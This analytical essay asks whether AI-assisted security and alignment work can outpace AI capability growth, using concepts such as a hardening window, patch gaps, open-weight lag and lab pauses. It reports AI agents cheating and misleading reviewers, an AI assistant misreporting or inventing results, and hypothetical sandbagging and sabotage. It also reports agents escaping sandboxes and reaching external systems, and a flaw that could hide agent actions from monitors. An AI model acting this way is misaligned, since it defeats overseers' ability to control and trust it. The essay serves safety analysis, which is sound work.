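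Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods found by AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Because the agents optimised these scores directly, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the top method for each of the ten failures improved the score. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements carried over only when the agents optimised for several different benchmarks rather than one.

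Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and taking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the result. The comparison also favours the agents because their advantage came from iteration, and the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI search for promising methods, and people then refine those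 methods.

One of their experiments resembles model A working on model B. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, reached 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the two models were close in capability (156 against 158 on a general index), and the agent was optimising the same kind of automated audit that measured its success. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

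AI agents did much worse at research when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

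The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors'. But they gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

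Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the reviewers knew AI had done the work, and that some of the project's leaders were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

Since Opus 4.8 did the main work in both studies, the different results probably come from the tasks. In Anthropic's experiment, testing a wrong idea took half an hour and produced a low score. The agents in the other study had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. Their weakness at this isn't limited to safety research, as one of the rejected papers was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. AI labour will therefore speed capability more than protection only if a larger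 share of capability research than of protection research consists of improving a score. That is plausible, but Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies consists of this.

### Work that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of safety research depends on judgement rather than on improving a score. Somebody must judge what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and people may get this wrong in consistent ways. Training AI on their judgements would teach it to make the same mistakes. It would also make the remaining errors harder to find, because training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

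AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which shows the model being tested what the test is for.

Even if each study is sound, the developer can combine them wrongly. Suppose ten studies suggest that B is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that invalidates them, the probability is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a helper can produce so many studies that nobody has time to trace the assumptions behind them.

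Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* replies that a lot of safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI could do a huge amount of this first. Some of it would test and improve methods for checking AI's work, such as debate or ways of detecting scheming. Those methods would then help people automate the more conceptual research. Carlsmith adds that companies face similar problems evaluating AI's work in other fields, including capability research. These problems will slow capability research too, and companies have a strong commercial reason to solve them.

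Anthropic's results support the first part of this reply. They give less support for the step from experiments to conceptual research, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not make even when reviews identified the main faults. Carlsmith also acknowledges that AI might automate capability research well before it automates science in general, and then the solutions from other fields would come too late.

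### Feedback that is dangerous to collect

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium, and experiments eventually helped persuade them otherwise. Safety researchers may not get a second try, because they may discover an error only after a dangerous system has been released.

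The note for the AI Security Institute compares testing an alignment method to testing a drug. A trial on patients is informative but may kill them, while a test in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body. Capability researchers have good options between these extremes, since they can release a product and see whether it makes money. The product may be dangerous, but learning whether it works is not. Alignment researchers can't safely test a method on superintelligence this way, because if the method failed, they would have released a misaligned superintelligence.

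One reply is that researchers can use safer substitutes. The four AI Security Institute researchers suggest testing an AI on safety questions that people answered after its training data ended, so its answers can be compared with known results. Chen and colleagues offer another substitute, hidden benchmarks, but they expect safety research to slow as the failures that matter become harder to reproduce. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and score. If a failure appears only after a model has worked by itself for days, testing each idea takes days too, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

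The objection also applies to some protections much more than others. When A attacks the sandbox, the developer soon learns whether it escaped, and can run the attack somewhere an escape would do no harm. A proof checker returns a result at once. AI labour might therefore speed up the hardening of software nearly as much as it speeds up capability research, at least against attackers no better than A. It would take longer to find out whether B is motivated to escape and whether A would notice. If the sandbox depends on both kinds of protection, the kind that improves more slowly determines how long the margin lasts.

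### A helper that can't be trusted

The discussion so far assumes the helper makes only honest mistakes. A scheming helper could sabotage its research or, as Carlsmith also warns, *sandbag* (deliberately do worse than it can). B may or may not be able to use a hole left by an honest mistake, but a saboteur can deliberately leave one that B will need.

A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the records of 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's experiment, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning,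 but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis and colleagues found no serious cheating. Five times, an AI assistant misreported or invented results, and the agent in charge caught the error each time because it had been instructed to check. This shows that cross-checking can catch careless errors, but a group of scheming systems might hide one another's misconduct.

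Greenblatt's main answer to the problem is to hand over to AI systems while they are still weak enough that scheming is less likely. Carlsmith points out that the first automated researchers need only match top human experts, so people don't have to detect sabotage by a superintelligence at that stage. A developer can also favour tasks where bad work is easy to spot, by asking the AI for proofs and working exploits and leaving broad judgements to people for longer. Protection then speeds up less, because people still do the slowest part of the work.

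Sandbagging may be harder to spot than sabotage, because it leaves no false result to find. If A worked at full strength on capability but held back on protection, the developer would see the sandbox improving slowly and might conclude that hardening it is difficult. The developer could check for this by comparing A's performance on protective and capability tasks of equal difficulty, but doing that well would require a common scale for the two kinds of progress, which nobody has yet.

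## How long the window for hardening lasts

However fast A works, the developer has only until some system can break out of the sandbox as it stands. Nobody can know in advance when this window for hardening will open or close, but researchers have measured how fast AI is improving at related tasks, and at least one company has published a forecast old enough to check.

### When there is no window

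Defenders may have no time to harden systems before attackers catch up, because building a protection and breaking it take much the same skill. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, tried Mythos on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to R&D World, its chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, thought the model's main improvement was that its findings came with working attack code instead of hedged speculation. This saved his engineers a lot of time, because they no longer had to work out whether a flaw was real. But that code is also most of what an attacker needs, so the ability to confirm flaws and the ability to exploit them arrived in the same model.

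Defenders can still have a window against outsiders if they get to use the model first, as they did when Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release. The window then lasts about as long as that head start.

A developer has no such head start over B, so it needs B to become useful for repairs before B can escape. Layers of defence help. Suppose an escape requires B to link three flaws, one in each layer. While B can find single flaws but can't yet link three, the developer can have B find them and close them one at a time. This period could be short, since Mythos already combined minor flaws into working attacks on Cloudflare's code.

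The window's length also matters less for the parts of the sandbox that A can prove correct, because the window only has to last long enough to finish the proof and install the code.

### Mosca's inequality

*Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that organisations must replace vulnerable ciphers before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. People planning the move to quantum-safe ciphers can check whether they have started early enough with a rule now named after Mosca, given in the online exercise *Mosca's Inequality*. An organisation is already too late if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time it needs to change ciphers, is longer than the time until a large quantum computer arrives.

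The two times add together because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. If changing ciphers takes five years, the organisation may still be sending messages under the old cipher at the end of the fifth year. If those messages have to stay secret for another ten years, the old cipher must hold for 15 years.

A similar rule works for the sandbox. Let $I$ be the time it takes to install a protection, $S$ the time it must then stay in service, and $B$ the time until some system can break it, all counted from today. The developer is in trouble if

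$$I + S > B.$$

An improved sandbox might take 6 months to install and then need to hold for 12 months. If a system able to break it is 12 months away, the sandbox will fail halfway through its service. In the last section's example, a margin of three doublings lasted 12 months when capability doubled every 4 months and nobody hardened the sandbox again.

The developer's problem is harder than Mosca's in one respect. Mosca's rule assumes the new cipher is sound and covers only whether it will arrive in time. The developer's new sandbox could fail while in use, and the old one could fail while engineers are still installing its replacement.

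One solution is to use each sandbox for less time. If the developer replaces the sandbox every 6 months, installation and service together take 12 months, and the schedule just works. But installing the replacement also takes 6 months, so that work has to begin the day the first improved sandbox goes into service, and the replacement has to withstand the AI systems that exist another 6 months later.

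The other solution is to install repairs faster, but this also has a limit. Some companies aim to have a repair running within two hours of a flaw becoming public. Bourzikas warned that if they don't leave enough time to test whether a repair breaks anything else, they will create worse bugs than the ones they fix. He preferred defences that still hold when repairs are late, such as dividing a network so that a flaw in one part doesn't expose the rest.

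### Measured growth rates

$B$ is the hardest quantity to estimate. Estimates usually start from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is how long a task can take people before the model fails half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used METR's results to calculate a stricter version, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. This 80% time horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos is included.

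METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

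This is bad for the developer, because models are probably improving faster at escaping from a sandbox, where an attempt either works or doesn't, than at judging whether B is safe.

AISI's tests are closer to an attack, asking a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

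These revisions would have changed the developer's plans. At 8 months per doubling, a margin of three doublings lasts 24 months, which is more than the 18 needed for installation and service. At 4.7 months per doubling, the margin lasts about 14 months, so the same plan fails even though the sandbox did not change between November and February.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over in many steps. A later version of Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that the improvement came from a newer version of the same model. A developer that tested its sandbox only for new models, and not for new versions, would have missed the improvement.

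The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch's data, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The index is the broadest of these measures and the least related to escaping from sandboxes.

### Why these rates don't give an attack level

It would be convenient to say that the attack level doubles every four months, but none of these measurements supports that.

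Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If doublings differ this much in difficulty, how strong a sandbox must be to withstand "three doublings" depends on the starting horizon.

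The tests also have too few hard tasks, so the measurements are weakest for the strongest models, whose abilities developers would most like to know. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

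The ranges that models attack in AISI's tests also have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems. A real sandbox has alarms and active defenders, so a model that does well on the ranges might still fail to escape.

Performance on real work may be improving more slowly than performance on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how soon AI will automate research, but it is less reassuring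 about break-ins, because finding software flaws is a fairly neat task and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

Public trends can also understate the capabilities a developer has to contain. Its sandbox has to hold its newest internal model, which may be months ahead of anything outsiders have tested.

### How much faster progress could become

All these rates describe the past. If AI speeds up AI research, $B$ could shrink while a protection is still being installed, and there are signs that this speedup has begun. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident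 that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and thought that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

There are several reasons to treat the evidence of acceleration with caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it is hard to see in public models alone. Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

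A single doubling of speed would be manageable if it stopped there. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop as

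$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research boost per index point} \times 6.5,$$

and progress keeps accelerating if the result is greater than 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data and means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.

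The threshold is then a research boost of about 15% per point. At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1% and produces another 1% gain in efficiency. With a smaller boost, each round is weaker than the one before.

To estimate the actual boost per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which was not yet enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the boost per point is rising.

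This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Changing only that assumption would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the boost. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

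Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared in September, before METR's assessment. The two don't conflict, because METR found that progress had sped up while Anthropic was also adding chips, and Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Delays between a better model and the research it makes possible can hide such a loop for a while, so a developer might not learn that its window for hardening was closing until the acceleration was well under way.

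In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) start from a later point, when AI can do all the work of AI research. They guess there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They assume that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. They also assume that each doubling of total research effort would produce 0.4 to 3.6 doublings of software efficiency, and that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. These ranges are wide because nobody has observed a fully automated research programme.

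The table shows how faster progress would affect the sandbox, assuming that progress is spread evenly over the year. As in the earlier example, the sandbox takes 6 months to install and would be breakable after 12 months at the present pace.

| Pace of progress | Time until the sandbox can be broken | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 12 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | None |
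| Three years of progress in one | 4 months | None |
| Ten years of progress in one | About 5 weeks | None |

Even a doubling makes the new sandbox useless on the day it goes into service. In the fastest case, the developer has little more than the month of lead time that Greenblatt assumes. AI might also shorten the installation, and a sandbox that only has to last for one generation of models can be replaced sooner when generations are shorter. But much of the outside world can't change its protections that fast. A power company that replaces its control systems every ten years will still need them to stay secure for that long.

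Cunningham and colleagues give one reason to expect a less general acceleration. They think progress may speed up first in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and stall when it reaches work that AI can't help with. Such a spurt might hardly affect the wider economy, but it could still close the window for hardening, because finding ways to break into software is easy to check. Writing proofs is too, so protections that rely on proofs might improve in the same spurt.

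### A forecast of three to five months

In May 2026 Lee Klarich, technology chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had three to five months to outpace their adversaries before AI-driven exploits started to become "the new norm".

Palo Alto Networks had some evidence for its forecast. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had helped the company find 75 vulnerabilities in its own products, more than seven times its usual number for a month. The company also had a commercial interest in the forecast. Its *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) repeats it while promoting the company's programme for defending against frontier AI. Others in the field were sceptical of the excitement. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing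 stunt" after the model found only one minor flaw in curl.

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would have access to such capabilities in six months. It later wrote in *A New Era of Security* (2026) that the timeline had "accelerated significantly". CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* gives the April estimate as within a year.

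It is also unclear what was supposed to end the window. Klarich wrote about AI-driven exploits becoming normal, while Axios reported that attackers would broadly gain the capabilities of frontier models. These two events could happen at quite different times, since criminals can do a lot of damage with older models that anyone can use.

Counting from 13 May, the window should have closed between mid-August and mid-October. CyberScoop quotes Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the company's threat intelligence team, as saying that five months after the April estimate, the team was "starting to see the early waves of this threat in the wild". His main example was an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a customer in under 10 hours. Rubin estimated this would have taken at least 10 days without AI. His colleague Sherrod DeGrippo said attackers were using AI at every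 stage of their work, but "piece by piece", and that fully automated attacks had not yet appeared.

On this account, the forecast was right about the direction but probably somewhat too early. "Early waves" had arrived within the predicted period, but they are not a new norm. Attacks may have become more common by October. The account comes from the company that made the forecast, and nobody independent appears to have checked it. A single fast attack also doesn't show that attackers had a model as capable as Mythos.

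The forecast gave every organisation the same deadline, but the window closes at different times for different defenders, depending on the protections they have in place and, just as much, on how long they take to install repairs. If the forecast was right, an organisation that needed six months to install its repairs was already too late on the day Klarich published it.

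## What shortens the window and what extends it

A protection that takes six months to install uses up six months of the window before it protects anything. During that delay, attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw and exploit it in systems that haven't installed the repair.

### The patch gap

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla's programmers add it, but users don't get the fix until the next release. This delay is called the *patch gap*. During it, an attacker can study the change to see which lines were wrong, which is far easier than searching millions of lines for an unknown flaw.

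In the sandbox example, A was at 100 and the easiest remaining escape required a capability of 130. Once a fix for that escape is public, a system at 105 might be able to work out the flaw from it. The fix protects anyone who has installed it, but for everyone else the margin has fallen from 30 to 5.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The experiment used GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. For each of six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from any visitor's computer. It could use only what was public when that release came out.

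It succeeded against all six releases, which Mozilla had shipped between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused the work or stopped it.

The $1,000 excludes most of the experiment's cost. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic test environment, although an attacker would have to do such preparation only once. The published fixes were also not enough to attack the most recent versions without a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers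 more than defenders overall.

Keeping source code secret is only a partial defence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's automatic update service takes 7 days to deliver a patch to 90% of registered devices. Mythos finished all 8 Windows exploits before any device would have installed the patch automatically.

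Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose that fixes become public at an even rate through the week, and that an attacker needs two days to turn a public fix into a working attack. The attacker would then have an attack ready before the release for five of every seven fixes. An attacker who needs only 12 hours would have one ready for 13 of every 14. With daily releases, people who update at once would always get the fix before the two-day attacker was ready, but the 12-hour attacker would still be ready before the release for half of the fixes.

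Ament and colleagues therefore advise programmers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Even that may not be enough. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it well before the public patch.

The developer of the sandbox is better placed than Mozilla, because it has far fewer machines to repair and doesn't have to publish its fixes. But a real sandbox contains other people's software. While testing its own defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had removed the cause about seven months earlier, in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had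 not yet released a version containing the fix.

### How soon outsiders catch up

A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards when people misuse it, but nobody can recall open weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. A developer that limits access to its strongest model therefore gives defenders a head start that lasts roughly until an open-weight model catches up.

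The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in attack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It ran open-weight models on 70 short security tasks and on its cyber ranges, then looked for closed models with similar results. GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

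The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached similar figures, judging GLM 5.2 to be level with a four-month-old model on cyber tasks and a six-month-old model overall. Epoch AI estimates the general lag at about four months.

AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. The next GLM model came close on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. The test covers only one component of Chrome. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but it had little reason to exaggerate how close a free model had come to its own.

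Competitors may be catching up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested Z.ai's GLM 5.2, suggested the model might be distilled from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If the claim is right, developers shorten their own lead when they sell access to their best models.

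Four months is a short time for organisations outside the leading companies. In the earlier example, an improved sandbox took six months to install. An organisation that started such a project on the day a new closed model came out would finish about two months after anyone could download a similarly capable model.

### Stolen weights

Theft can eliminate the lag. Someone who copies B's weights can use B's abilities that same day without being monitored by the developer, and can remove its safeguards as they could with an open-weight model. They can also use the copy to look for flaws in the sandbox that holds the original.

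Anthropic concluded in early April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The company also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

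Restricting outgoing traffic sets something close to a physical limit on how fast a thief can copy a model's weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries a megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, and somebody may notice in that time. The same limit applies to a model that tries to copy itself out. But it doesn't help if the thief can walk out with a disk, or if an engineer has opened a faster connection for some other purpose.

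### Using a system before its protections are ready

The developer can also close the window itself by putting B to work before the sandbox is ready. Competition makes this tempting. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Internal use can outgrow protections without anyone deciding that it should. By spring, Anthropic was running autonomous agents at a scale its access controls and monitoring were not built for. It was also creating training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. The human share of the work set the pace, which is the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes, and problems began to arrive faster than staff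 could fix them. Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for repair.

During 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems without permission during security tests. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake in a test environment run by another company. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

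The OpenAI escape is evidence about how strong a sandbox has to be, but the Anthropic incidents are poor evidence on that question because the sandbox was open. They show that a developer can estimate B's abilities correctly and still misjudge the window, because the protection it is counting on isn't there. The $f_n$ used earlier describes the sandbox as installed, so a developer that calculates it from the design may get a number that is far too high.

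The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research have since found several more such vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

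A missing protection is easy to detect if someone looks. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A does this job in the hopeful argument. Testing the models' behaviour in advance had worked less well. Anthropic later said in an assessment of the incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

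### Pausing to harden

OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed parts of their work so their protections could catch up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause in August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the date its largest training run restarted. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic's most recent delay.

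| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What it strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Sandboxes, network isolation, monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Isolation, and a monitor that blocks escape attempts |
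| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Software flaws, network restrictions, shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Isolated clusters, 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, more safety staff |

Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and internal use in which a model had tools. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. This part of the safety tax continues after the pause ends.

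The August work missed some weaknesses. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. According to the Tribune, OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

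A pause helps most if the helper keeps working through it. In the earlier model, capability doubles every $T_c$ months and protection every $T_p$ months. If a developer stops capability growth for $P$ months while hardening continues, the margin lasts longer by

$$P \times \frac{T_p}{T_p - T_c}$$

months, as long as protection is the slower of the two. With doubling times of 4 and 6 months, that is three times the length of the pause, so a six-week delay adds 18 weeks. If nobody hardens anything, the delay adds only its own six weeks.

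Real pauses probably gain less than this. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time. An 11-day pause is long enough for software patches and network rules, but is unlikely to be long enough to settle whether a model can be trusted.

Two months after OpenAI resumed training, neither company's staff seemed confident that the problem was under control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many of them think the strongest models inside their companies are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of this reporting and said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January.

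### The case for a longer delay

Some company leaders want much more time than these pauses gave. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. Amodei, whose essay that day called for the slowdown, has asked for "an extra year or two".

The argument for this is that safety work takes time, and if the next generation of AI arrives before people know how to make it safe, they may not get another chance. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that this remains true even if AI does most of the safety work, since AI would work faster but still need some time.

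He also thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals will always race. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country values a future that it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. The first country can then expect the following:

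| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 63 | 16 |
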